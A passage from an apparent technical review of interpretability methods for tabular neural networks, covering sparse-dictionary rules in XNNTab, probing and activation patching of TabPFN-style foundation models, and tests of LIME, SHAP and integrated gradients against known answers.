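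Rewriting the last layer barely lowers performance, with XNNTab scoring at most 0.001 below the MLP. XNNTab also beats logistic regression and the decision tree on every dataset except the loan data, where it ties with logistic regression. XGBoost beats XNNTab on six datasets, by 0.064 on Covertype and by at most 0.02 on the other five.

The comparison with readable models is weaker than it looks because it leaves out generalized additive models, and its decision trees could be up to 20 levels deep, which is too deep for anyone to read in full.

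### How much of a prediction the rules explain

The figures Elhadri and colleagues report for XNNTab don't support their description of it as "fully interpretable", which they base on its prediction being a simple linear combination of entries with clear meanings. On Adult, an average of 28.7 of the 64 entries are active for each person. With a little over two conditions per rule, understanding one prediction means reading more than 60 conditions and weighing them against one another. On Covertype, an average of 115 entries are active, which means about 250 conditions. The Covertype dictionary is no larger than the layer, with 175 entries for 175 units, and it is hardly sparse, since two thirds of its entries are active at a time.

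The rules also leave out many of the rows they are meant to describe. One Adult entry responds strongly to 978 people, and its rule is "female, aged 18 or under and working at most 24 hours a week". The rule covers only 236 of the 978 (24 percent), and nothing explains why the other 742 activate the entry. The best of the 15 Adult rules the paper lists covers 82 percent of its group. Some entries have no rule because they rarely fire or Skope-rules finds nothing suitable, but they still contribute to the prediction when they fire.

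Even a rule that covered its whole group would not be equivalent to the entry, because a rule is only true or false, while an activation can take any positive value. The model multiplies the activation by the entry's weight, so two people who satisfy the same rule can receive different contributions from the entry. A natural test would be to replace every activation with its rule and measure how often the predictions stay the same, but Elhadri and colleagues don't report one.

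Many of the entries also overlap. Three of those listed for Adult describe unmarried people with limited education, whose maximum ages are 37, 34 and 31. An earlier workshop paper on the same system, *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks for Tabular Data* (Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025), says that several rules are redundant and suggests pruning them. It also reports that with a stricter cut-off, which counts only the strongest activations, the rules cover more of their groups but fewer entries get a rule.

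XNNTab is easiest to interpret on Spambase, where the MLP's last hidden layer has only five units and the dictionary has ten entries. About three entries are active for each email. One of the five rules combines a low frequency of "edu", frequent exclamation marks and a run of at least ten capital letters, which is a recognizable description of spam. But each rule covers only 31 to 56 percent of the emails in its group.

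Elhadri and colleagues don't test whether each dictionary entry stands for one thing. They took that idea from work on language models and assumed that it holds for tabular data. They also don't compare the dictionaries from different training runs. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) concludes that a sparse autoencoder can function well without its features being reproducible, so a second run on the same table might produce a different set of rules.

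The XNNTab paper acknowledges that the rule learning is post hoc and not always complete. XNNTab therefore has an intrinsic explanation in terms of unnamed entries and a post hoc method for naming them. An ordinary MLP already has the same kind of intrinsic explanation, with hidden units in place of entries. XNNTab improves on this by naming the entries, though only partially.

### What a successful probe shows

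A linear probe predicts a quantity $q$ from a hidden representation with an ordinary regression:

$$\hat q = a^\top h + c$$

Fitting the probe changes only $a$ and $c$, and the network stays frozen. Researchers usually report the probe's $R^2$ on new rows. An $R^2$ of 1 means a perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average. For the two-unit shortfall network, fitting a linear probe for the shortfall gives $a = (1, 1)$ and $c = -10$, with an $R^2$ of 1 for borrowers in the usual range.

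A high $R^2$ shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. In the network from the discussion of Garson's measure, two extra hidden units copy the branch number and their effects on the output cancel. A probe would recover the branch number perfectly, yet changing the branch number never changes a prediction.

A probe may also compute a quantity that the layer itself does not. If a layer only copied the repayment and the income, a linear probe could still recover their difference, and a probe with hidden units could recover the shortfall. In *Mechanistic Evidence for Spectral Structures in Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, Sharma, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) gave a network points from a wave and probed it for the wave's frequency. A probe with hidden units reached an $R^2$ of at least 0.99 even on an untrained network with random weights. A linear probe reached only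 0.18 on the untrained network but 0.998 after training. Comparing a simple probe's results on the trained and untrained networks can therefore at least show that training organized the information.

To find out whether a network uses the information, a researcher has to intervene. In activation patching, the researcher runs the network on two inputs, A and B, copies part of B's hidden representation into the run on A, and lets the network finish. If the copied part matters, the prediction for A moves towards the prediction for B. Sharma and colleagues measure the effect as

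$$\text{effect} = 1 - \frac{\text{squared distance from the patched prediction to B's}}{\text{squared distance from A's prediction to B's}}$$

so that 0 means no movement and 1 a complete transfer.

### Probing TabPFN

In 2026 several groups applied these methods to tabular foundation models, which developers train in advance on many tables, usually synthetic ones. The best known, TabPFN, takes a table's labelled rows and a new row, and predicts the new row's label without changing its own weights.

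These models are transformers, so findings about them apply only in part to the MLPs that a lender might train. They contain attention as well as MLP layers, and attention moves information between rows and between columns. A lender's MLP stores what it has learned about borrowers in its weights, whereas TabPFN infers the pattern anew from the rows it receives.

That difference appeared when Gupta, Sethi and Kumar (2026) tried to read regression coefficients out of TabPFN in *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass*. They generated tables in which $z = \alpha x + \beta y$, with different coefficients in each table, and ran TabPFN on each table separately. A probe for $\alpha$ and $\beta$ performed poorly even on its own training data, so the model apparently had no fixed place for "the coefficient of $x$". They then joined the tables into one, with an extra column showing which pair of coefficients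 applied, and the probe worked well from the sixth layer onwards.

The probe's success is weaker evidence than it seems, because each value of the extra column goes with exactly one pair of coefficients. A probe that can tell the groups apart can therefore predict the coefficients even if the model doesn't represent them. Gupta and colleagues themselves suspect this happened.

Gupta and colleagues had more convincing results with tables in which $z = a \cdot b + c$. A linear probe could recover the product $a \cdot b$ from the middle layers, but less well from the later ones, where the model forms its final answer. A linear probe cannot compute the product from the columns $a$ and $b$ alone, so an earlier part of the model must have multiplied them, at least approximately. They take this as a sign that the model follows the order of operations. However, a layer of random units can also contain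 a good approximation to a product of two columns, and they report no comparison with an untrained model.

*Causal graph fusion across incomplete cohorts and causal steering of tabular foundation models* (2026) gives a reason to probe several parts of a model together. It tested whether TabPFN's attention between two columns reveals that one causes the other. Each layer has six attention heads, which compute attention separately and in parallel. The average AUC for a single head was about 0.51, barely better than guessing (0.5). A probe on all six heads together reached 0.68.

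### A search for single-concept units

Knauer and Rodner (2026) looked instead for a single unit that is readable on its own. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* is named after the neuroscience idea of a brain cell that responds only to one's grandmother. They ran TabPFN on hospital emergency records with 64 columns, such as heart rate and earlier admissions, and compared the model's 2,304 units with the patients' diagnosis codes.

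For each unit and diagnosis, they first calculated the share $p$ of all units that carry at least as much information about the diagnosis. If only one unit in a thousand is as informative, $p$ is 0.001 and the surprisal, $-\log p$, is high. A unit's selectivity for a diagnosis $j$ is then

$$\text{selectivity}_j = \frac{-\log p_j}{\sum_c -\log p_c}$$

which is 1 if the unit stands out for that diagnosis alone. They searched for the best combination of surprisal and selectivity in each of four prediction tasks:

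| Task | Diagnosis group of the best unit | Selectivity | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer to intensive care within 12 hours | Congenital malformations | 0.73 | Yes |
| Admission to hospital | Transport accidents | 0.62 | Yes |
| Death in hospital | Transport accidents | 0.53 | No |
| Death or intensive care | Transport accidents | 0.30 | No |

Most units were neither informative nor selective, and Knauer and Rodner conclude that they found no true grandmother cells. The units' labels are also hard to make sense of. For example, the unit labelled as congenital malformations was most closely related to earlier intensive-care admissions, heart rate and an underactive thyroid, which seem to reflect general ill health more than malformations.

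This is far from Cammarata's 90 percent estimate for a language model, but the two studies measured different things. Cammarata looked at what made each unit fire and then described it. Knauer and Rodner started with a list of diagnoses, which TabPFN was not predicting, so a unit with a single clear function that isn't on the list, such as detecting an unstable pulse, could score poorly.

### From decodable to used

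In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026) disabled one early component of a model called TabICLv2, and the model's accuracy fell by 28 percentage points. The accuracy of a probe trained on the intact model also fell, to 0.555. But a new probe trained on the damaged model reached 0.752, not far below the 0.812 a probe achieved before the damage. Most of the information about the classes had survived, but in a form the rest of the network could no longer use. Judging the component by the new probe alone would have understated its importance.

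They also worked out how three models with nearly equal accuracy (0.854 to 0.864 over 49 datasets) arrive at their predictions. TabPFN v2 behaves as if it takes a vote among the labelled rows. At one late layer, its attention concentrates on a handful of rows, and an attention-weighted vote among them has an average correlation of 0.89 with the model's predicted probabilities. When they spread the attention at that layer evenly over all rows, accuracy fell from 0.87 to 0.49, the accuracy of always guessing the most common class. TabICLv2 instead behaves as if it averages the hidden representations of each class and picks the class with the nearest average. Applying the vote to TabICLv2 or the averages to TabPFN lowered accuracy by 33 to 40 points.

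So an analyst can infer little about how models work internally from their equal accuracy. The voting rule may also allow explanations without named features, since a lender could show which past borrowers had the most weight in a decision. This wouldn't explain why the model treats those borrowers as similar, because the model learns that similarity from data.

Attention patterns alone can mislead about which heads matter. In *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied the three attention heads in each layer of TabPFN-2.5, again on $z = a \cdot b + c$. Two heads in the first layer concentrated equally on a few columns. Removing one of them had about five times the effect of removing any other head in any layer, while removing the other had almost no effect. When the target combined 50 columns, the most important head was near the end of the network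 instead. They tested only these two synthetic tasks.

Sharma and colleagues give the strongest evidence that a model uses what a probe finds. They probed seven networks, including four released tabular foundation models, for how quickly the target rises and falls as an input column changes. A linear probe recovered this frequency with an $R^2$ of at least 0.95 in all seven. One was a small model they had trained only on step-shaped data with no waves, generated from decision trees. They then ranked the 192 directions in its last layer by correlation with frequency and patched the top 16. Patching these had an average effect of 0.68, compared with 0.06 for 16 random directions and 0.01 for the 16 least correlated.

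Real tables have no known frequency to check against, so for these the directions were ranked only by how much they varied. Across eight pairs of real datasets with 5 to 499 columns, patching 64 of the 192 directions at TabPFN's middle layer transferred 85 to 95 percent of the achievable effect in seven pairs and 59 percent in the other. Patching random directions transferred 6 to 35 percent. This locates where the information passes through the model but doesn't identify what each of the 64 directions represents.

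### Layers that repeat each other's work

Later layers can compensate for a removed part, so seeing no change after removing it doesn't prove that the part was idle. Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger (2026) demonstrated this in *Is One Layer Enough?*, which covers six tabular foundation models and 49 datasets. They trained a separate output stage for every layer to track prediction quality through the network after skipping a layer. Skipping an early layer usually did lasting damage. When they skipped a middle or late layer, the prediction often got worse and then recovered a few layers later.

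The researchers suspected that many layers were repeating a similar refinement, so they trained three small models to test this. A model with one layer was clearly worse than a model with six. But a model that applied one layer six times performed almost identically to the six-layer model, with 20 percent of its parameters. Describing each layer separately may therefore be the wrong goal when explaining such a network, since the layers may not have separate functions.

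Balef and colleagues also found that useful predictions could be read from early layers in all six models. But Biloš and colleagues found that linear probes on TabPFN v2 stayed near chance through most of the network, then jumped in accuracy from 0.47 to 0.78 between the eighth and ninth layers. The results probably differ because Balef and colleagues adapted the model's own output stage to each layer, which can extract more than a linear probe.

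An ordinary MLP has less of this redundancy. Each layer of a transformer adds its result to a running total that passes through the whole network, so the total still reaches later layers when one layer is removed. In an ordinary MLP, each layer receives only the output of the one before.

### Circuit methods on tabular autoencoders

In *Posterior-Calibrated Causal Circuits in Variational Autoencoders*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) studied networks closer to MLPs. A variational autoencoder compresses each row into a few numbers, ten in this study, and then reconstructs the row from them, whereas a sparse autoencoder usually expands a representation. The networks had fully connected ReLU layers. The researchers trained five types of variational autoencoder on four tables and one set of simple synthetic images, with three runs of each, for 75 runs in all. They then traced circuits, the routes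 that information takes through a network, using methods developed on images. They state in the paper's subtitle that image-domain interpretability "fails on tabular data".

One test was whether each of the ten numbers specializes in one group of columns, such as demographics or employment. If $P_d$ is the distribution of number $d$'s responses over $G$ groups and $H$ is its entropy, which is highest when the responses are evenly spread, the modularity is

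$$1 - \frac{1}{10}\sum_{d=1}^{10} \frac{H(P_d)}{\log G}$$

Modularity is 1 if every number responds to a single group and 0 if every number responds equally to all of them. The abstract reports modularity about 50 percent lower on tables than on images, but the averages in the results are 0.092 for tables and 0.125 for images, a difference of 26 percent. Both are close to zero, so the image networks weren't very modular either. Grouping the columns at random lowered the average over all 75 runs only from 0.099 to 0.080.

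Roy and colleagues' explanation is still plausible. In the synthetic images, shape, size and position vary independently, so a network can easily assign different numbers to them. In a census table, age, education and occupation are correlated, so training does little to make the network represent them separately. The same correlations would make it harder for a sparse autoencoder to separate them. But the comparison uses only one set of artificial images, so it is unclear how much of the difference is due to the data being tabular.

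Roy and colleagues found a much larger contrast in the β-VAE, a variational autoencoder that penalizes its ten numbers for carrying too much information, to encourage each to represent a separate factor. On the images, changing one of these numbers altered the output about 80 percent as much as in a standard variational autoencoder. On Adult, the figure was less than 1 percent and the reconstruction error was twice as high, so the network had practically stopped using the ten numbers. They attribute this to the mixture of column types, since a uniform penalty is too severe when some columns carry far more information than others. They tried only one penalty strength, and a milder one might have kept the numbers in use.

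Causal mediation analysis also failed on both the tables and the images. This method changes some of the inputs, freezes one hidden layer at its original values, and measures how much of the effect disappears. In all 75 networks, freezing any layer removed essentially the whole effect. These networks, like any plain MLP, have no connections that skip layers, so all information has to pass through every layer and freezing one blocks it. To distinguish between parts of an MLP, an analyst has to freeze or patch selected units or directions within a layer, as Sharma and colleagues did in their transformers.

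## Testing feature attributions where the right answer is known

Attribution methods score how much each input column contributed to a single prediction. The columns already have names, so this avoids the problem of naming hidden units. However, real tables don't come with correct attributions to check against, and different methods often disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Researchers have built tests with known answers to find out which methods can be trusted, and for what.

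### LIME, Shapley values and integrated gradients

One test case is a model that outputs the shortfall itself, $f(x) = \max(0, x_1 - x_2)$, for a borrower with a repayment of $x_1 = 5$ and spare income of $x_2 = 2$.

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) generates artificial rows $z_1, \dots, z_n$ around the borrower's row $x$, runs the model on each, and fits a linear regression to the outputs:

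$$\min_{a,\,b} \; \sum_{k=1}^{n} \pi_k \left(f(z_k) - a - b^\top z_k\right)^2$$

The weight $\pi_k$ is larger for rows closer to $x$, and the slopes $b$ are the explanation. If the artificial rows are all close to the borrower, the ReLU is on for all of them and the slopes are 1 and −1. If they have a standard deviation of 3 in each column and equal weights, the ReLU is off for about a quarter of them, and the slopes shrink to about 0.76 and −0.76. So the explanation depends on how wide a neighbourhood the analyst chooses.

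Shapley values come from game theory, and SHAP is the best-known framework for applying them to models. They divide up the difference between the borrower's prediction and the prediction for a baseline row $x'$, such as an average borrower. Let $v(S)$ be the model's output when the columns in the set $S$ have the borrower's values and the rest have the baseline's. With $d$ columns, the Shapley value of column $i$ is

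$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the columns in $S$ come before $i$. The order matters because columns can contain some of the same information. In a medical example from *The uniqueness of SHAP depends on how you handle external information*, a positive swab test raises the predicted probability almost to 1, so learning afterwards that the patient has a fever adds only 0.03.

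Integrated gradients uses slopes instead of subsets. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the borrower and adds up each column's slope along the way:

$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\,d\alpha$$

With both Shapley values and integrated gradients, the attributions add up to $f(x) - f(x')$. LIME's slopes generally don't.

### Why an MLP usually needs estimates

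In a linear model, revealing column $i$ changes the output by $w_i(x_i - x'_i)$ whichever columns came before it, so no averaging is necessary.

Trees have a shortcut too, because a leaf depends only on the few columns in its conditions. Suppose that only the borrower meets the leaf's conditions on $a$ of these columns, only the baseline meets them on $b$ others, and both meet the rest. A mixed row then reaches the leaf only if it takes the $a$ columns from the borrower and the $b$ columns from the baseline. If the leaf predicts $c$, it contributes

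$$+\,c\,\frac{(a-1)!\;b!}{(a+b)!} \;\text{ to each of the } a \text{ columns}, \qquad -\,c\,\frac{a!\;(b-1)!}{(a+b)!} \;\text{ to each of the } b \text{ columns}$$

A program can add up these amounts leaf by leaf and, for an ensemble, tree by tree. Algorithms that use a tree's structure in this way are usually called TreeSHAP. Integrated gradients doesn't work here because a tree has no slopes to add up.

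An MLP has neither shortcut in general. Each hidden unit mixes all the columns, and any subset of them may decide whether it is on. An exact calculation with 20 columns takes $2^{20}$, or about a million, runs of the model for each baseline row, and with 35 columns it takes 34 billion. (Villani and McBurney's shortcut rarely applies when a network has many regions.) Kernel SHAP therefore runs the model on a sample of subsets and fits a regression:

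$$\min_{\phi} \sum_{S} k(S)\Big[v(S) - v(\varnothing) - \sum_{i \in S}\phi_i\Big]^2, \qquad k(S) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}$$

The sum leaves out the empty and full sets, and the $\phi_i$ must add up to the total difference. The solution is exactly the Shapley values if the sum includes every other subset, and an estimate if it includes only a sample of them.

### Two models with the same attributions

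Take a baseline borrower with a repayment of 3 and spare income of 4, who has no shortfall. The borrower at (5, 2) has a shortfall of 3. If only the repayment changes from the baseline, the output is $f(5, 4) = 1$, and if only the income changes, it is $f(3, 2) = 1$. Averaging over the two possible orders gives

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12(1 - 0) + \tfrac12(3 - 1) = 1.5, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12(1 - 0) + \tfrac12(3 - 1) = 1.5$$

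Integrated gradients gives the same answer. The ReLU is off for the first quarter of the line from (3, 4) to (5, 2) and on for the rest, so each column gets $2 \times \tfrac34 = 1.5$.

Now compare the linear model $g(x) = 0.75(x_1 - x_2) + 0.75$. Its attributions are $0.75 \times (5 - 3) = 1.5$ and $-0.75 \times (2 - 4) = 1.5$, exactly the same, but the models differ elsewhere:

| Repayment, spare income | Shortfall model $f$ | Linear model $g$ |
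|---|---|---|
| 3, 4 (baseline) | 0 | 0 |
| 5, 2 (borrower) | 3 | 3 |
| 3, 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 5, 4 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 3, 6 | 0 | −1.5 |

The two attributions don't show the ReLU, so a loan officer can't tell from them that extra income stops mattering once it covers the repayment, which is what the learned feature represents. The 1.5 also isn't the effect of changing one column, since cutting the borrower's repayment from 5 to 3 lowers the shortfall by 2.

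Measuring the interaction between the two columns would tell these models apart. In $f$, changing both columns together adds 3, while changing each alone adds 1, so the interaction is $3 - 1 - 1 = 1$. In $g$, it is $3 - 1.5 - 1.5 = 0$. The Shapley values don't show the interaction separately because they split it equally between the two columns. Explaining the borrower at (3, 6) would also help, since spare income gets an attribution of 0 under $f$ and −1.5 under $g$. But with many columns, an analyst who keeps explaining more borrowers is reconstructing the function row by row.

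### An impossibility theorem

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved that this kind of ambiguity is general. Their theorem covers any attribution method that is complete and linear, including Shapley values and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline's average prediction. It is linear if, when a model is a sum of one-column functions, each column gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone.

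The idea of the proof is visible with a single column. Suppose the repayment is 5 and the baseline is 3. Completeness forces the attribution to equal $f(5) - f(3)$, whatever the model does in between or beyond. Here are three small ReLU networks:

| Network | $f(3)$ | $f(5)$ | Attribution | Slope at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\max(0, x - 4)$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $\max(0, x - 3) - \max(0, x - 4)$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
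| $2\max(0, x - 3) - 3\max(0, x - 4)$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

A slightly smaller repayment lowers the first output, leaves the second unchanged and raises the third. Someone who sees only the attribution can't tell what advice to give. All three functions could also be curves in a generalized additive model, but there the analyst could tell them apart by plotting the curve.

Bilodeau and colleagues state the result as a limit on tests. A user wants to decide between two behaviours near the row, for example whether the output rises or falls with a column. Specificity is the chance of correctly accepting the first behaviour, and sensitivity is the chance of correctly detecting the second, each for the least favourable model. Any test based only on a complete and linear attribution satisfies

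$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin flip, with both at one half, already reaches this limit.

The theorem has two further conditions. The baseline must put some weight outside the neighbourhood that the question is about, as it usually does when the baseline is an average borrower. The class of models must also be rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest near the row with a function made of two linear pieces elsewhere. Reasonably large ReLU networks meet this second condition. Linear regressions don't, and for linear regressions the attribution does determine the effect of a change.

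This is a worst-case result, so it leaves open how often attributions mislead about ordinary models. Bilodeau and colleagues give one average-case calculation for the functions $ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. At $x = 1$, the attribution and the slope differ in sign between 25 and 50 percent of the time for a broad range of baselines.

They also ran experiments on small ReLU networks trained on five tables: wine origin, credit approval, chess outcomes, protein location and the age of abalone. For each table they trained ten networks and explained 20 rows. They got the known answers from the networks themselves by moving one column at a time by up to 10 percent of its range and recording whether the output was higher on average after an increase or a decrease, and whether it changed much at all.

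On both questions, SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over slightly altered copies of the row, sometimes did much better but also failed in many cases. Integrated gradients generally did worse with column averages as the baseline than with column minimums, and the researchers point out that a user cannot know the right baseline in advance.

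This design tests whether attributions predict the effect of a moderate change, which a rejected applicant needs to know. Shapley values are designed to divide up the difference from the baseline, and the design doesn't test whether attributions do that correctly.

### Replies to the theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend answering the question directly by running the model on altered rows. If a model's output can't change faster than its inputs, their formula implies that five random evaluations have a 92 percent chance of detecting whether a 5 percent change in one column can move the output by 1 percent. For ten columns changing together, they estimate about 20,000 evaluations. Either test takes a lender little computation, but the number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of columns that change at once.

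Other papers try to improve the attributions. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that the problem is worse than Bilodeau and colleagues suggest, because attributions to single columns fail even on very simple functions with one group of correlated columns. It proposes scoring groups of columns instead. For the loan table, a joint score for repayment and income would capture their interaction in a single number, though it still wouldn't describe the ReLU. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) traces known failures to the choice of value function and argues that corrected scores can be used safely.

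*Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* offers a more practical defence. It calls the demand for a flawless definition "explainability perfectionism" and accepts the criticisms mainly as guidance for research. This position is reasonable for an analyst who uses SHAP to look for suspicious columns and then checks them, but it is little help to an applicant who gets only the attribution.

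Shapley values satisfy both completeness and linearity, so the theorem does not quite prove what Sarpong and Commey take it to mean, that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. The problem is that these properties don't answer the question people ask. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (2022) comes closer to showing a conflict between requirements. It proves that for some continuous models, no attribution method can both point every applicant towards a change that helps and vary smoothly from one applicant to the next.

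### Borrowers who don't exist

To compute $v(S)$, SHAP usually combines some of the borrower's values with some of the baseline's, and the resulting row may be unlike any real one. This can matter a lot for an MLP, because training does little to constrain the network's output far from the data.

The two-unit network discussed earlier, $\max(0, -z) + \max(0, z + 10) - 10$ with $z = x_1 - x_2$, equals the shortfall for everyone whose spare income is less than the repayment plus 10. Suppose the borrower has a repayment of 20 and spare income of 22, and the baseline has 5 and 7. Both have $z = -2$, so each network outputs 0 for both. For the mixed row with a repayment of 5 and spare income of 22, the one-unit network still outputs 0, but the two-unit network outputs 7. The Shapley values for repayment and spare income are therefore 6.5 and −6.5 in the one-unit network but 3 and −3 in the two-unit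 network, even if the two networks agree on every real borrower.

An alternative is to average the model's output over real rows that share the borrower's known values:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big]$$

Sarpong and Commey explain that this conditional version stays close to the data but is hard to estimate, and that it agrees with the usual version only if the columns are independent. It can also give credit to a column that the model ignores. If $f(x) = x_1$ and a second column always equals the first, knowing either column reveals the prediction, so each gets half the credit.

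Conditional SHAP values don't guarantee a reliable ranking either. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once when columns are correlated, and extends the result to conditional SHAP when two columns play symmetric roles. In its simulations, two columns with equal effects swapped order about half the time, which is hardly a fault in SHAP because neither column was more important.

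Averaging attributions over many rows doesn't remove the problem of unrealistic inputs. Analysts often discard columns whose average absolute SHAP value is small. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) examine this practice in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*. Suppose two yes/no columns always agree, with both at 0 in half the rows and both at 1 in the other half, and a network computes $x_1 + \text{XOR}(x_1, x_2)$. Using the data as the baseline, the second column's Shapley value is exactly zero on every real row, yet changing that column alone always changes the output by 1. Dropping it would be harmless only as long as the two columns agreed.

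Integrated gradients has a similar difficulty, since a straight line between two real rows can pass through impossible ones. In *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (2026), the points on the straight line had a total negative log-likelihood (higher means less probable) of 41.7, compared with 12.3 for a path through real people's data. The paper rightly adds that the improbable points matter only if they affect the model's gradients.

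### A transparent model as the answer key

If a model's parts are readable, one can compare a post hoc explanation with the model itself. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues did this in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026), using an explainable boosting machine, which is a generalized additive model with some two-column terms. They trained it on a US health survey of 442,067 respondents to identify people who had had a heart attack, and ranked the columns by their exact importance in the fitted model.

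Kendall's $\tau$ measures how well each method's ranking of the columns agrees with the true ranking. It is the share of column pairs that the two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Kernel SHAP scored 0.724 with 25 explanation samples and 0.870 with 500, so it ordered about 86 and 94 percent of the pairs correctly. LIME stayed near 0.63 regardless of the number of samples. About six of its top ten columns were among the true top ten, which gives an overlap of 0.45 when the number of shared columns is divided by the number of distinct columns across the two lists.

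The method and the answer key concern the same model, so a difference between models cannot explain the errors. TreeSHAP's score of 0.884 in the same study is less informative because TreeSHAP explained an XGBoost model, which may itself rank the columns differently. LIME's score may also be low partly because a local slope measures sensitivity, whereas the answer key measures how much each term contributes across the population.

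The result gives some confidence in Kernel SHAP as an estimator of overall importance. But this is an easy test, because the model is mostly a sum of curves that each depend on one column, and it has no hidden layer in which columns can mix. An average ranking can also be accurate even when the explanation of one person's prediction is inaccurate.

### Planted columns

Researchers can test explanations of neural networks on tables they generate themselves, having chosen which columns matter. *Post-Hoc Feature Selection Layer for Neural Networks Interpretability* (Suwa, Silveira e Silva and Grisci, 2026) used two such tables. One had 500 rows and 50 binary columns, and the outcome was the XOR of two of those columns. The other had 3,000 rows and 100 numerical columns, 30 of them informative.

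They were testing a method of their own, which puts one trainable weight in front of each column of a finished network:

$$x' = \max(0, w) \odot x, \qquad \hat y = f(x')$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying each column by its own weight. The weights start at 1. Training then adjusts them to improve the predictions while the network stays frozen. A penalty pushes unneeded weights towards zero. The final weights serve as importance scores.

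Every method found the two XOR columns on every run, even though neither column is informative alone and the network had to learn the combination. On the larger table, the established methods, including integrated gradients and a gradient-based version of SHAP, placed 96 to 99 percent of the informative columns in their top 30. The new layer placed 90.6 percent there and was less consistent between runs. An earlier version of the layer, trained together with its own network from the start, found all 30.

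These scores are much better than those of Bilodeau and colleagues because finding out which columns a network uses is easier than finding out what would happen if one of them changed. The XOR columns would also rank in the top two if the outcome were their sum, so a perfect ranking doesn't show that anyone has understood the hidden representation.

The answer key records which columns are informative in the data, but the network may not use all of them. If it ignored one of the 30 informative columns, an accurate attribution would look wrong. This is a minor worry for the XOR table, since the network was 99.9 percent accurate and must have used both columns. Another problem is that adding the new layer improved accuracy on the larger table, so the layer's weights describe a modified network rather than the one Suwa and colleagues set out to explain.

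### Planted interactions

*The Role of Feature Interactions in Graph-based Tabular Deep Learning* (Dubbeldam, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) tested four networks that each provide a graph of how columns relate. Three pass information between columns along a graph with trainable connections, and the fourth is a transformer whose attention weights can serve as a graph. Other researchers had judged such graphs by whether the connections looked sensible.

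Dubbeldam and colleagues generated tables with ten columns and a known graph, trained four networks to predict one column from the others, and checked whether true connections had higher weights than false ones. The AUC was about 0.5 for all four, no better than chance, even with 100,000 rows. A statistical method designed to recover graphs scored close to 1 on the simpler tables and reasonably well on the others.

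This is strong evidence against treating the maps as a description of the data. It is weaker evidence about what the networks learned, because a connection in the true graph means that two columns remain dependent once all the others are known, which is not the same as an interaction. In the simpler tables, which came from a multivariate normal distribution, the best prediction is a weighted sum and contains no interactions. Training also doesn't reward a network for representing a dependence between two inputs that doesn't help it predict the target.

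Restricting the networks to the true graph's connections improved predictions for three of the four, mostly when there were few rows. The study didn't include an ordinary MLP, which has no built-in map to check. Tsang and colleagues' test on synthetic functions is closer to that case, and the weights of suitably constrained MLPs did identify interacting pairs there.

### Explaining a network that has learned nothing

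When the correct explanations for real data are unknown, an untrained network is as useful a control for attributions as it is for probes. If its explanations look as good as a trained network's, their plausibility must come from the data or the attribution method.

*Prediction-to-Pathway Tracing* (Grundy, 2026) applied this control to a cancer classifier that used convolution and attention, not a plain MLP. The classifier identified 33 tumour types from the activity of 60,660 genes with 93.1 percent accuracy. An attribution that multiplies each gene's slope by its value picked out well-known markers, such as the prostate gene KLK3. The resulting gene lists had 54 significant associations with known biological signatures, compared with an average of 14.9 for random genes of similar activity.

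Untrained networks also produced gene lists with significant associations that fitted the right tissues, as did ranking genes by average activity without any network. This is probably because multiplying by the value favours highly active genes whatever the slopes are, and the most active genes in a tissue tend to be characteristic of it.

Grundy then replaced the ten top genes for each tumour type and measured how far the trained network's margin for the correct answer fell, in log-odds:

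| Source of the gene ranking | Fall in margin |
|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, trained network | 29.3 |
| Slope times value, trained network | 28.6 |
| Untrained network | 19.9 |
| Average activity | 17.1 |
| Slope alone, trained network | less than 1 |
| Random genes of similar activity | less than 1 |

The trained network's rankings performed better, so they contain information about what it learned, but the untrained network's ranking still achieved about two thirds of the effect. The trained rankings were also unstable, with an average overlap of only 0.23 between the marker lists from different random starts.

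Slopes alone did worst here, although they were among the better methods for Bilodeau and colleagues. The two tests measure the effects of different changes. A slope estimates the effect of a small change to one column, whereas Grundy replaced the values of ten columns entirely. An analyst therefore has to decide which change matters before choosing a method. Replacing values can again create inputs unlike any real patient.

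*Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) tests attributions on simulated cells whose gene network is fully known. It compares the trained model with two controls, one that is random throughout and one in which only the output stage is untrained. This comparison can separate the effects of the architecture, the early training and the final task.

### Metrics without an answer key

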